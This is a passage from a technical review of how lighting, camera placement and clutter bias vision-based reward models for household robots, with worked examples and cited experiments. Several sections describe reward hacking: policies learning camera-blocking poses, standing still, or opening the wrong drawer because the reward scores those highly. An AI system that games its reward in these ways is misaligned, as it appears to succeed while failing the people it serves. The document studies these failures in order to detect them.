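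The logarithm makes TOPReward sensitive to small changes at low probabilities. If a reflection raises the probability of "True" from 0.02 to 0.04, the model still gives completion a very low probability, but r rises by ln 2, about 0.69, as much as it would for a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. For progress curves, Chen and colleagues also rescale each recording so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the cup never moves and a drifting reflection produces raw scores of −4.00, −3.95 and −3.90, the rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, the same as for steady progress through the task. Chen and colleagues use the rescaling only for evaluation and display, because the minimum and maximum are unknown until the recording ends.

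RoboReward gives only whole grades, so a small disturbance often leaves the grade unchanged but can shift it by a full point, for example from 4 to 5. Its error also varies widely between test sets. Lee and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.665 grades over all their test sets but 1.394 on one set of two-armed towel tasks. The error of OpenAI's GPT-5, a general model from 2025, ranged from 0.283 to 1.366. The test sets differ in robot, task and camera at once, so these gaps can't be attributed to appearance, but they do show that a low average error doesn't guarantee accurate grades in a particular room.

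Comparing two images is sometimes easier than grading one, but not when the difference between them is small. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two frames showed more progress on eight simulated kitchen tasks. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on a policy's own successes and failures, was right 93.6% of the time. The researchers matched each failure with a success from the same starting conditions, so the model could not use the room or the initial layout to tell them apart.

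In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues regard the output of an untuned foundation model as a rough prior that needs further processing before it can serve as a reward. The choice of processing matters a great deal when the score contains an error.

### The same error in four uses

In this example, an unfamiliar lamp makes a progress score too high by an error b = 0.2. The numbers that follow are illustrative unless a source is cited.

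If the robot receives its raw score as a reward at every step, the error b adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 to the return over 50 steps, or about 7.9 with a discount factor of 0.99. This is harmless if every attempt lasts exactly 50 steps, because all behaviours gain the same amount. It becomes a problem when success ends the attempt, because a robot that finishes early receives the error fewer times.

ReWiND gives the robot the progress score as a reward at every step, then adds a bonus and ends the attempt when the robot succeeds. With a bonus of 15 and no discounting, a policy that puts the cup on the tray in 20 steps, gaining 0.05 in progress at each, earns 10.5 plus the bonus, or 25.5. A policy that brings the cup halfway in ten steps and holds it there for the remaining 40 earns 22.75, so finishing earns more when the lamp is off. Turning on the lamp adds 0.2 to the score at every step, which raises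 the total to 29.5 for finishing and 32.75 for waiting, so training then favours holding the cup halfway. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a person decided when the robot had succeeded, so a changed image could not directly affect the bonus.

An error of −0.2 has the opposite effect. It makes the reward negative in the early steps of a task, where true progress is below 0.2. If knocking the cup to the floor ends the attempt, a policy that rarely succeeds may get a higher total reward by ending it quickly.

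**Changes in the score as reward.** Engineers can remove most of this effect by paying for improvement. Potential-based shaping adds the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is the score, s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. If Φ is always too high by b, F changes by γb − b = −(1 − γ)b. That is 0 at γ = 1 and only −0.002 per step at γ = 0.99. A lamp that comes on in the middle of the task is different, because it raises Φ(s′) but not Φ(s). At γ = 1 the robot receives 0.2 once although the cup has not moved. If the lamp goes off again, the robot loses the 0.2, so flickering earns nothing overall. An attempt that ends with the lamp on keeps it.

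It is tempting to conclude that shaping makes a visual reward safe, since it is known for leaving the best policy unchanged. That guarantee concerns the reward to which the shaping is added. Ma and colleagues split VIP's reward into two parts:

R = (1 − γ)S(o_{t+1}) + [γS(o_{t+1}) − S(o_t)].

The bracketed term is shaping, and the rest is the plain distance to the goal picture. Adding shaping does not change which policy is best, so the policy that is best for the plain distance stays best. If evening light makes a cup behind the tray look closest to the goal picture, the policy that puts the cup there still scores highest.

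Suppose the robot stops when the score reaches 0.6. At a true progress of 0.5, the cup is still in the gripper, but a lamp raises the score to 0.7 and the robot stops. In training, the robot would also receive the success bonus for this unfinished task. With an error of −0.2, a state that should score 0.75 scores 0.55, and the robot carries on. Errors don't change the decision to stop when the score is far enough from the threshold, so the same lamp may have no effect when the tray is empty but make the robot stop early when the task is nearly finished.

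Even when the lighting stays the same, one threshold may not suit every task. Zhang and colleagues decided against using one with ReWiND because the range of scores varied between unfamiliar tasks. To detect success, Chen and colleagues rely partly on the change in score during a recording instead of its absolute level. They compute ln p(True) − ln p(False) at several points and subtract the average of the first three values from the average of the last three. This removes the effect of a lamp that shifts all of these values equally, but not the effect of a lamp that comes on midway. They combine the result with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. That answer isn't corrected by subtraction, so a constant shift can still affect the combined score.

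Suppose a lamp that is switched on in the evening raises each recording's score by 0.2. Two evening recordings that should score 0.7 and 0.6 receive 0.9 and 0.8, so their order is still correct. If the better one was made in the morning, with the lamp off, it scores 0.7 and wrongly ranks below the other, which scores 0.8. In a larger collection, this error changes which recordings an engineer keeps. For example, if there are 100 morning and 100 evening recordings, and the true quality of each group is spread evenly from 0 to 1, an engineer who keeps the top half by score sets the cut at 0.6. That keeps 40 morning recordings and 60 evening ones, some of which should score only 0.4.

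Robots that choose between possible next actions are less exposed to this. Sudhakar and colleagues generate a predicted image for each candidate action and have their model compare the images in pairs. All the predictions start from the same current view, so a lamp that is on in one image is normally on in all of them. Choosing actions this way raised the average success rate by 11% on their real-world tasks.

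Scores can also be used to weight training steps. To train on imperfect demonstrations, Chen and colleagues give each step the weight exp(0.2 × (r_t − r_{t−1})), capped at 2. If a lamp doubles the probability of "True" at one step, that step's weight rises by only about 15%. Their weighted training beat ordinary imitation on all six real tasks, and on two of them success rose from 7 to 10 out of 10. When Ma and colleagues used GVL in a similar way on a two-armed robot, weighting improved four of seven tasks, but success fell from 6 to 4 out of 10 at opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 at removing gears. The overhead camera did not show progress clearly enough in either of these tasks, which may explain the drops, though ten trials per task leave a lot of room for chance.

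### When the robot can influence the image

In these examples the lamp came on regardless of what the robot did. An error becomes exploitable when the robot's own actions affect it. If r*_t is the correct reward and b(o_t) is the error caused by the image, the policy maximises

E^π[Σ r_t] = E^π[Σ r*_t] + E^π[Σ b(o_t)].

When no action affects b and all attempts have the same length, the last term is the same for every policy, so training cannot increase it. If actions affect b, a policy can get more reward by raising the last term than by doing the task.

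A robot at home can change what its cameras record in many ways. Its arm casts shadows and blocks the view. A wrist camera moves with every action, and the head camera on a humanoid such as NEO moves whenever the robot turns or bends. If a robot holds the cup directly between the camera and the tray, hiding the gap beneath the cup, the score might be 0.9 when true progress is 0.5. The robot can learn this pose without understanding the camera. If it reaches the pose by chance a few times, training makes the pose more frequent.

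That last scenario is inferred rather than observed in a real home, but simulations have produced the same pattern. Escontrela and colleagues found that, at the full frame rate, VIPER gave high likelihoods to a robot arm that stood still, because a motionless scene is easy to predict. The trained policies rarely moved or touched anything. Using only every fourth frame reduced the problem. In the VIP experiments, Ma and colleagues used a search procedure to find movements with a high reward. When they allowed more searching, success with VIP rose from about 30% to about 45% of tasks, while success with the other image embeddings fell. They attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the longer search found movements that scored highly but did not accomplish the task.

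### Retraining on the robot's own recordings

A robot that stays in one home could record its attempts, score them and train its policy on those with high scores. If the score has an error that depends on the room, that error carries over from each round of training to the next.

In an invented example, a robot initially puts the cup on the tray in 50% of attempts, puts it behind the tray in 30%, and fails obviously in the other 20%. The camera faces a window, and because of the glare the reward model accepts only 60% of the correct placements. The camera is also low, so cups behind the tray appear to be on it, and the model accepts 90% of them. It accepts 10% of the obvious failures. After each round, the policy reproduces the three outcomes in the same proportions as the accepted recordings. The table shows how the example develops over three rounds.

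| Rounds of retraining | Cup on the tray | Cup behind the tray | Obvious failure | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 59% |
| 1 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 72% |
| 2 | 42% | 57% | 0.5% | 77% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | under 0.1% | 80% |

True success rises slightly in the first round and then falls by a third, but an engineer who monitored only the acceptance rate would conclude that the robot was improving steadily. Success rises at first because the filter starts out slightly better than chance, accepting 60% of successes and 58% of all failures. It removes the obvious failures almost at once, and nearly all the remaining failures are cups behind the tray. The filter accepts 90% of these but only 60% of correct placements, so the ratio of misplaced cups to correct placements grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in every round. Checking the filter on the first batch of recordings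 would therefore overstate how well it works on the third.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a single round of filtering and training in simulation. Ma and colleagues collected 1,000 attempts at each of six two-armed tasks from policies that succeeded about half the time, then trained new policies on the attempts that a filter accepted. SuccessVQA, a filter that asks a VLM whether the task succeeded, had a precision of 0.33, so about one accepted attempt in three was a real success. Training on its selection often gave worse results than training on all the attempts. GVL's filter had a precision of 0.71 and improved the policies, which suggests that an imperfect filter can be worth using for at least one round. The experiment did not repeat the cycle or change the lighting, so it does not show how quickly an error caused by conditions in a room would build up.

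More recordings from the same home would not correct the hypothetical robot's errors, because the window is in the same place every day and the errors are all in the same direction. Recordings from many homes might reduce their effect, provided the cameras were at different heights and faced different ways.

The error becomes harder to remove if the engineer also retrains the reward model on the accepted recordings, because cups behind the tray then enter its training data as examples of success. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that labels made by a model inherit that model's biases and errors. Even if someone later removed the original cause by closing the blinds and raising the camera, so that the gap between cup and tray was plainly visible, the retrained model could still accept the cup, since its training data now include that position as correct.

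## Lighting and camera position

The most direct test of a reward model's stability is to score one execution, change only the image and score it again. Researchers published several such tests in 2026, most of them in simulators or on edited video.

### What a lamp changes and what a camera changes

A lamp mainly changes pixel values. Across a patch of the image, it roughly turns each value I into a·I + b. The outline of the cup and the gap between the cup and the rim of the tray stay where they were. The image still contains the evidence for the correct score, so a good enough model could find it.

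Moving the camera changes how clearly an image shows whether a cup is on a tray or behind it. If a level camera is at height h above the tray's surface, a point on that surface at distance D appears f·h/D pixels below the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 300 and h = 0.4 metres, the base of a cup 1.2 metres away appears 100 pixels below the centre. If the cup is 15 centimetres further back, behind the tray, its base appears 89 pixels below the centre (ignoring the thickness of the tray). Lowering the camera by 20 centimetres halves the difference, from 11 pixels to under 6. When the camera is level with the tray's surface, the difference is zero, and adjusting the brightness cannot restore it. The cup behind the tray also looks 11% smaller, but this helps only if the model has information about the cup's actual size.

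Turning a camera has a milder effect than moving it. When a camera rotates about the centre of its lens, how far each point shifts in the image depends on the point's direction but not its distance. The picture stretches and loses a strip at one side, but nothing hidden behind an object comes into view. Software can therefore imitate a small rotation from an existing recording, except for a strip at one edge. It can't imitate moving the camera to another shelf, because the recording doesn't contain the surfaces that would become visible from there.

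Strong light from a lamp or window can also hide the relation between objects that a reward model must judge, as effectively as a badly placed camera does. Suppose a white cup has a pixel value of 200 and the white tray under it has 180. Direct sun multiplies both by 1.5, to 300 and 270, but an ordinary image stores nothing above 255, so both become 255 and the edge between cup and tray disappears. A bright window behind a dark cup can cause the opposite problem, because the camera shortens its exposure and the cup merges with its own shadow.

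### Four reward models on the same videos

Li and colleagues also turned the camera sideways by 8 degrees (a yaw) and heavily changed the lighting. The table shows these results beside those for the shifted camera, as percentage changes in reward.

| Videos | Change to the image | ReWiND | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | DiTaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | camera pose shifted | 60.8 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
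| Real | camera yaw of 8° | 30.0 | 34.7 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Real | heavy lighting change | 10.2 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Simulated | camera pose shifted | 59.5 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 24.3 |
| Simulated | camera yaw of 8° | 55.0 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 28.3 |
| Simulated | heavy lighting change | 30.1 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 19.4 |

DiTaR changed least in every row. The other three models differ in whether lighting or camera position affects them more. On real videos, ReWiND reacted six times as strongly to the shifted camera as to the changed lighting, while VIPER reacted almost three times as strongly to the lighting. The reason may be that VIPER adds up log-probabilities over the whole picture, so a change in light affects nearly every term. ReWiND relies on general-purpose image features, which may tolerate a change of brightness better than a change of layout. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

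The size of DiTaR's lead is uncertain because Li and colleagues developed DiTaR, ran all the tests themselves and trained the models on different data. DiTaR learned from a broad mixture of footage, 95% of it from real robots: 38% from AgiBotWorld, 38% from DROID and 19% from Bridge. The other three models learned from expert videos of the specific simulated tasks, and Li and colleagues do not say whether these models had any real footage before the test on real videos. Their large changes in that test could reflect unfamiliar footage as much as a weakness in the method. In simulation, where the other three had the more closely matched training data, DiTaR still came first, but by a smaller margin.

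Percentages can also mislead when comparing rewards with different scales. A fall from 1.0 to 0.9 is a 10% change. If 9 is added to every reward, the same fall is from 10.0 to 9.9, a 1% change, although both rewards favour the same behaviour in attempts of equal length. In one simulated clip with the image zoomed by a factor of 1.25, VIPER's average reward changed by 314% and DiTaR's by 1.4%. The ratio between these figures is a poor guide to how much worse a robot trained with VIPER would perform.

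A further test in the ManiSkill simulator compared only DiTaR and ReWiND, at larger angles. ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 times as much as DiTaR's at a yaw of 4 degrees, 10.7 times as much at 24 degrees and 6.6 times as much at 32 degrees. Li and colleagues describe these turns as synthetic. They also rendered the same executions from a second camera. This is a harder test if that camera is in a different position, because objects then shift relative to each other in the image. With the second camera, DiTaR's reward changed by 3.2% and ReWiND's by 18.5%.

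### How DiTaR separates the task from the rest

DiTaR is designed to discard irrelevant changes before it calculates a reward. A pretrained video compressor first turns a five-frame clip into two blocks of numbers, V₀ for the start of the clip and V₁ for the rest. Training then has two stages, and in both the model learns to rebuild V₁.

In the first stage, a decoder D receives V₀, the instruction e_ℓ and a small code z_irr that an encoder extracts from the clip:

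V̂₁ = V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, e_ℓ).

The instruction already tells the decoder what the robot is doing. Because z_irr has little capacity, training encourages the encoder to use it for whatever the instruction leaves out. In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze the encoder and decoder, remove the instruction and train a second encoder to fill its place:

V̂₁ = V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, z_rel).

The new code z_rel now has to supply from the video what the sentence used to supply. This is the task-relevant code, and DiTaR bases its reward on it. Another network predicts z_rel from the preceding frames and the instruction. If e_t is the squared error of that prediction, the reward is

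r_t = φ_t − φ_{t−4}, with φ_t = exp(−e_t).

The robot therefore earns a reward when its movement fits the expected course of the task better than it did four frames earlier.

The equations suggest why a steady lamp has little effect. Its light is already in V₀, so neither code has to represent it. But it can still have some influence, because the preceding frames enter the prediction without passing through the two encoders. If an unfamiliar lamp adds 0.1 to e_t at every moment, every φ is multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Each reward is the difference between two φ values, so all the rewards also come out about 10% smaller.

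The meaning of "task-relevant" also depends on the instruction. "Put the cup on the tray" does not specify that the cup should stay upright, so the training does not guarantee that z_rel records whether the cup has tipped over. When Li and colleagues replaced z_rel with a code learned in a single training stage without language, final success on 12 simulated tasks fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. This supports the two-stage design as a way to train policies, but they did not repeat the camera and lighting tests with the single-stage code.

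### Giving the model the camera's position

DiTaR has to cope with a new viewpoint without any information about where the camera is. AnyviewMeter, the adapted version of Robometer from Tu and colleagues, receives that information as an input. A calibration procedure measures the camera's position, orientation and lens. For each cell in an 8 × 8 grid over the image, the software then calculates the line in the room along which the camera is looking:

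r = (d, m), with m = c × d.

Here c is the position of the camera, d is the direction of the line and × is the cross product. Two level cameras, 0.4 and 0.2 metres above the tray, can both look along d = (1, 0, 0), so the direction alone cannot distinguish them. If both are directly above the origin, their values of m are (0, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0), so the six numbers in r distinguish them.

AnyviewMeter adds these numbers to the image features and also uses them to determine which parts of the images to relate to each other. With two cameras, it processes the frames together instead of scoring each video separately. Robometer normally reads its input in order, and each item can use information only from earlier ones. If the frames from cameras A and B alternate, B's frame can use information from the frame A took at the same instant, but A's frame can't use information from B's. Tu and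 colleagues changed this rule so that both frames from one instant can use information from each other, but still not from later instants.

The paper compares this system with the original Robometer and with a version of Robometer fine-tuned on ordinary colour (RGB) images, without camera positions. Each task had its own adapted model, trained on 420 simulated executions. The test cameras fell into four groups: horizontal angles covered in training, angles at the edge of that range, angles far outside it, and lenses with a different field of view. The table shows the mean absolute error in progress estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, for PushCube, a task in which an arm pushes a cube to a target.

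| Model on PushCube | Familiar angles | Edge angles | Far angles | Changed field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Robometer, one view | 0.2423 | 0.2343 | 0.2624 | 0.2447 |
| RGB fine-tuning, one view | 0.0736 | 0.0970 | 0.1633 | 0.0744 |
| RGB fine-tuning, average of two views | 0.0672 | 0.0772 | 0.1111 | 0.0678 |
| AnyviewMeter, two views read jointly | 0.0330 | 0.0396 | 0.0430 | 0.0343 |

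Fine-tuning on the task made the score much more accurate, especially from camera positions similar to those in training. The RGB model's error more than doubled at far angles, from 0.0736 to 0.1633. Tests from familiar angles alone would not have revealed this increase. The original Robometer had a larger error in every group, but its error varied less between groups.

At far camera angles, the RGB model's error nearly doubled on inserting a peg, from 0.0587 to 0.1117, but fell slightly on picking up a cube and on stacking cubes. The difference may come from the direction of the decisive movement relative to the camera. A cube pushed along the camera's line of sight hardly moves in the image as it approaches the target, but seen from the side, it moves across the image. A camera position that suits placing a cup may therefore not suit pushing a drawer shut.

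The labels in these simulated tests come from the true state of the scene, so the errors measure progress on the task and not just the passage of time. The test is slightly easier than it looks because Tu and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep partly by its error on camera groups left out of training. Only the group with a changed field of view played no part in that choice. In the two-view tests, one camera also stayed in the same standard position throughout, so every model had a dependable view.

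### Why two cameras can be worse than one

Averaging scores from several cameras can give worse results than using the best camera alone. Tu and colleagues tested this with the original Robometer on 30 executions of picking up a cube. The score from the best camera had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging it with the score from the worst camera lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501.

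Averaging the scores from two cameras can hide progress that one of them captures. Suppose a robot makes steady progress over three moments. The reward model gives scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from a camera with a good view, but 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 from a camera behind the robot's arm. The averages are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.55, which have no correlation with progress. Averaging reduces error when the cameras' errors are independent and similar in size, but here one camera has a large error and the other has none.

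On the peg task, weighting the cameras equally gave a correlation of 0.743, compared with 0.646 when the camera with the clearer view got more weight. Joint processing avoids the need to choose weights in advance, because the model can combine details from both images before producing a score. A second camera still helps only if it captures the relation that the first one misses.

Most of AnyviewMeter's advantage with two cameras comes from this joint processing rather than from the camera position data. At far angles on PushCube, a model that read both views together without position data had an error of 0.0639, compared with 0.1111 for averaging. On the cube-picking task, with everything else equal, adding the camera lines lowered the far-angle error from 0.0371 to 0.0335. The lines helped more with only one camera, reducing the error on the same task by 14% to 27%, depending on the camera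 group. The reduction was no larger at unfamiliar angles than at familiar ones, so the position data seem to help the model interpret images in general rather than specifically helping it extrapolate to new viewpoints. All these figures come from single training runs.

On a real robot with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, AnyviewMeter had an average error of 0.081 over three tasks, compared with 0.103 for averaged RGB fine-tuning. The training and test recordings came from the same camera set-up, so this experiment did not test a changed viewpoint.

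The choice of camera can also make published results look better. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that uses two views to reduce obstruction and is trained with varied gripper camera positions. The model put pairs of simulated moments in the right order more than 80% of the time when their true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 of the full range, but this result is for the camera arrangement and instruction wording that worked best on each task. That arrangement may not be possible in a home, where the position of a shelf may limit where the camera can go.

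### Edited frames and switching viewpoints

The reward model in *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to cope with a wide range of changes to the image. It compares short clips of a robot's attempt with one successful demonstration and uses the position of the best-matching clip in the demonstration as the progress score, ignoring low-confidence matches. To test it, Yang, Wang and colleagues edited the frames of a successful shirt-folding attempt in four ways. They added white spots and halos to imitate glare, tinted the picture green, covered part of it with a black box, and warped its perspective to imitate a tilted camera. The demonstration was a separate, unedited recording. In all four cases, the estimated progress stayed close to the straight line that they treat as ideal.

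This is encouraging because, in practice, the reference video may come from good conditions and the robot may later work in poor ones. However, the test used a single execution with digital edits, and the paper gives no error figures for it. The edits were also similar to those used in training, when Yang and colleagues randomly changed colours and cropped the frames. The perspective warp only imitates a turned camera, so it could not hide the far side of the shirt or reveal anything new.

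Using a successful attempt makes the test even easier. RARM's progress score can only rise or stay level, because the formula keeps the previous value whenever a new match is weaker or lies further back. In a successful attempt, this rule tends to hide moments when the edited image wrongly matches a clip from earlier in the demonstration. The test did not include a failed fold that glare or a black box makes look finished, which is a more worrying case. Yang and colleagues expect the model to become less robust under large changes of viewpoint or scene.

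Policies were also trained on a real robot while the lighting, background clutter and object positions varied. After 90 training attempts with RARM's reward, the robot folded a shirt in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 of 30 with Robometer's. The conditions varied together, so the result can't be attributed to better tolerance of lighting changes.

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a harsher viewpoint test in simulation. They started with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and plotted its embeddings of five tasks filmed from three viewpoints. The embeddings grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. A robot pressing a button was closer to a robot opening a door from the same angle than to the same button press from another angle.

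To correct this, Zhou and colleagues trained two encoders on 500 simulated images, one for the scene and one for the view. If z_s is the scene code of one image and z_v is the view code of another, a decoder has to produce the first scene as seen from the second viewpoint. A further term in the loss,

1 − cos(z_s, z_s′),

pulls together the scene codes z_s and z_s′ of one scene filmed from two positions. The decoder's task keeps the encoder from returning the same code for every image. After training, they discard the view encoder and calculate rewards from the scene code.

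In another test, the camera switched at random every five steps during an ideal execution. The reward from the original CLIP model swung sharply at the switches, while the reward from the trained scene encoder followed a consistent curve. Subtracting the first image would not cancel these changes, just as it would not cancel the effect of a lamp that comes on midway. The paper shows the result as curves and gives no average over many executions.

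Zhou and colleagues also used the reward to train policies on two tasks with three different camera set-ups, and success reached a high level with all three. The policies received the exact state of the simulated scene and no images, so the camera could influence them only through the reward. This makes the result unusually clear evidence about a reward model. However, it comes from the same simulator that supplied the 500 training images, where pictures of the same scene can be matched exactly. Collecting such pairs in a kitchen would require several synchronised cameras, or keeping everything still while moving one.

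### Evidence from real lamps and moved cameras

The most realistic lighting tests evaluate policies rather than reward models. *RoHIL* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) changed lamps and window light around a real arm with a wrist camera. The arm had learned four tasks at one workstation using HIL-SERL, an existing method that combines trial and error with human corrections and normally achieves near-perfect success where it trains. At 60% of the strongest lighting change in the study, success ranged from 13% on a circuit breaker task to 50% on inserting a USB plug.

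In simulation, *RoboLab* (2026) found nearly the opposite. General-purpose policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials despite shadows, changes in colour temperature and a 500-fold range of light intensity. They were much more sensitive to the position of the wrist camera, but tolerated changes to the external camera better. The two results may differ because the policies in RoHIL learned under one set of lamps, whereas general-purpose policies usually learn from more varied footage. Simulated light may also be easier to handle than real light. Either way, a change in lighting is not necessarily harmless just because it leaves the geometry unchanged.

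Even fairly small camera shifts lowered success rates. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark, a policy called X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of cases with the original camera. With a shift at a quarter of the benchmark's full strength, success fell to 36.0% if the camera moved before the attempt began and to 51.7% if it moved partway through. A policy can benefit from starting in the familiar view. A reward model that judges only the final image would not have this benefit, but one that uses the whole video might.

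These figures can't be converted into reward errors. A policy has to choose precise movements, so a small position error can make it miss the cup, whereas a reward model may only have to recognise that the cup is on the tray. However, people watching can usually see a failed grasp but may not notice a wrong score.

RoHIL suggests a useful way to test reward models. Zhang and colleagues used a video model to relight their recordings for further training, and they copied the original rewards to the relit versions. This assumes that the correct reward doesn't depend on the light, so a stable reward model should score both versions the same. A tester could check this by comparing scores for the original and relit videos, including videos of failed attempts. The relit images would be more realistic than a green tint, though they would still depend on how well the video model imitates shadows and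 reflections.

### Sunset, backlight and a bumped camera

None of these studies measured how a reward model's score responded when a real lamp was changed or a real camera was moved while a cup stayed in place on a real tray. The effects of these ordinary events therefore remain untested.

At sunset, colour and brightness change over an hour or more, often until someone switches on a lamp. Daylight is almost constant during a 30-second attempt, so the change might hardly affect a reward based on differences between nearby frames. But a stopping threshold that an engineer chose at noon may not suit the scores the model gives in the evening. The published tests compare a video with one altered version of it and don't measure how a score changes through an evening.

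In a backlit scene, a bright window causes the camera's automatic exposure to darken the image, and dark objects lose detail. RARM's artificial glare covers parts of the image with white but does not darken the rest as a camera would. Reflections on a steel tray are also difficult because they move when the robot or a person moves. A tint applied evenly to every frame reproduces none of these effects.

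A bumped camera usually both turns and moves, and it stays in its new position until someone notices. The bump would also make AnyviewMeter's calibration wrong. If a cleaner tilts a camera by 5 degrees and the software keeps the old measurements, the calculated line to a cup 1.2 metres away misses it by about 10 centimetres, two-thirds of the distance between the cup on the tray and the cup behind it in the level-camera example. Tu and colleagues have not yet established how sensitive their model is to such errors, so it is unclear whether outdated position data would be better or worse than none.

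## Clutter and unusual objects

A cereal box in front of the tray can hide the cup, leaving the reward model without evidence of whether the robot has moved it. A second cup can look like the one the robot should move, so the model may give credit when the robot hasn't moved the right one. Few training videos are likely to show cutlery with thick handles for weak hands, pill organisers or walking frames, so the model may score tasks involving these objects too high or too low.

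### Clutter that hides the target

When a cereal box hides the tray, the camera still records the arm carrying a cup behind the box and coming back empty. If 90% of the training attempts with this movement succeeded, a well-fitted model gives it a reward of about 0.9. A robot that succeeds half the time in the new kitchen still gets about 0.9 for every attempt, even when the cup falls over behind the box. A progress score that depends on seeing the cup may instead drop as soon as the cup disappears, so the robot loses reward for a movement the task requires.

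Most studies of clutter test policies rather than reward models. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban et al., 2025) tested five policies in 6,000 simulated scenes with between 1 and 12 household objects added. The added objects left space around the target and never hid more than half of it, so the robot could always grasp it. Even so, the success rate fell from 71% to 47% for the policy π₀ and from 74% to 48% for CogACT. Success dropped steeply as soon as something covered part of the target, then levelled off once about 20% was hidden.

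Like the results of the lighting and camera tests on policies, these figures can't be converted into reward errors. Rasouli and colleagues counted a task as successful even if the arm hit something on the way. By that rule, π₀ succeeded in 47% of scenes, but it succeeded without touching any distractor in only 9%. A reward model that checks only whether the cup reached the tray would give full reward to a robot that knocked over a glass of water on the way.

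*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), another policy benchmark, alters what a robot's cameras show during a simulated attempt. Covering up the target object lowered the success rate of π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, only from 97% to 93%. The paper attributes this to policies relying on where objects usually are. That can work for a policy as long as the object is in its usual place, but a reward model can't rely on usual positions because it has to tell whether the object ended up where expected.

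### Robots that use the wrong object

The same tendency causes failures when objects move. In *LIBERO-VPro*, adding an object with the target's category, colour, shape or function lowered π₀.₅'s success rate by at most nine percentage points. When a different object took the target's usual place, the success rate fell to 22% for π₀.₅ and 4% for another policy, OpenVLA-OFT. On a real arm, with ten trials per task, π₀.₅ went from ten successes to one on a pick-and-place task and to none on a simpler task. In experiments by Rasouli and colleagues, robots sometimes picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and a single distractor was enough to cause errors on a real arm. People at home rarely put things back in exactly the same place, so a reward model there will probably have to judge many attempts in which the robot handles the wrong object.

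Wrong placements are hard to judge because, according to Liang and colleagues' survey, they look like progress until someone checks them against the instruction. The evidence on how well current models make this check is mixed. In the Robometer experiment, Liang and colleagues gave a robot arm the task of taking a bowl out of a dish rack on a cluttered table. During training, RoboReward accepted 6 real successes and 45 failures as successful, while Robometer accepted 18 real successes and no failures.

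Robometer did much worse when the right and wrong objects were two drawers in one cabinet. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer when the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator assigned these labels using the drawers' positions, which the reward models did not receive.

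The researchers started from a policy that had learned only from demonstrations. They trained it further in five separate runs of 5,040 attempts each, using Robometer's success score at the end of each attempt as the reward. As a control, they repeated the training with the true opening of the middle drawer as the reward. The table shows the change in outcomes in percentage points, based on 512 test attempts per policy.

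| Reward used in training | Success (17.2% at first) | Wrong-object failure (14.1% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer raised the robot's success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer from one in seven to one in four. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the second change and concluded that the training worked. A general improvement at opening drawers doesn't explain the increase in errors, because the arm also improved in the control runs, which used the true reward, while wrong-object failures hardly changed. Over eight runs per reward, the gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the control was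 8.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

The published recipe in the table adds progress scores and ends an attempt once Robometer's success score exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the score exceeded this threshold in 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a real arm in front of a full-size copy of the cabinet. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true reward. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points, but its direction is clear. Robometer also scored wrong-object failures above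 successes on the real video, giving the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average of 0.59 and its successes 0.34.

### Why a good accuracy figure hid the problem

On simulated attempts by the starting policy, before training, Robometer's AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.850. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, little better than chance.

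Both figures are correct, because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures together. Then

A(S, F) = λ · A(S, W) + (1 − λ) · A(S, N),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here 72 of 424 failures did, so λ is 0.17. The other 352 were mostly feeble attempts in which little moved, and Robometer recognised them easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. The average is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even a model that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success would still score 0.76 overall.

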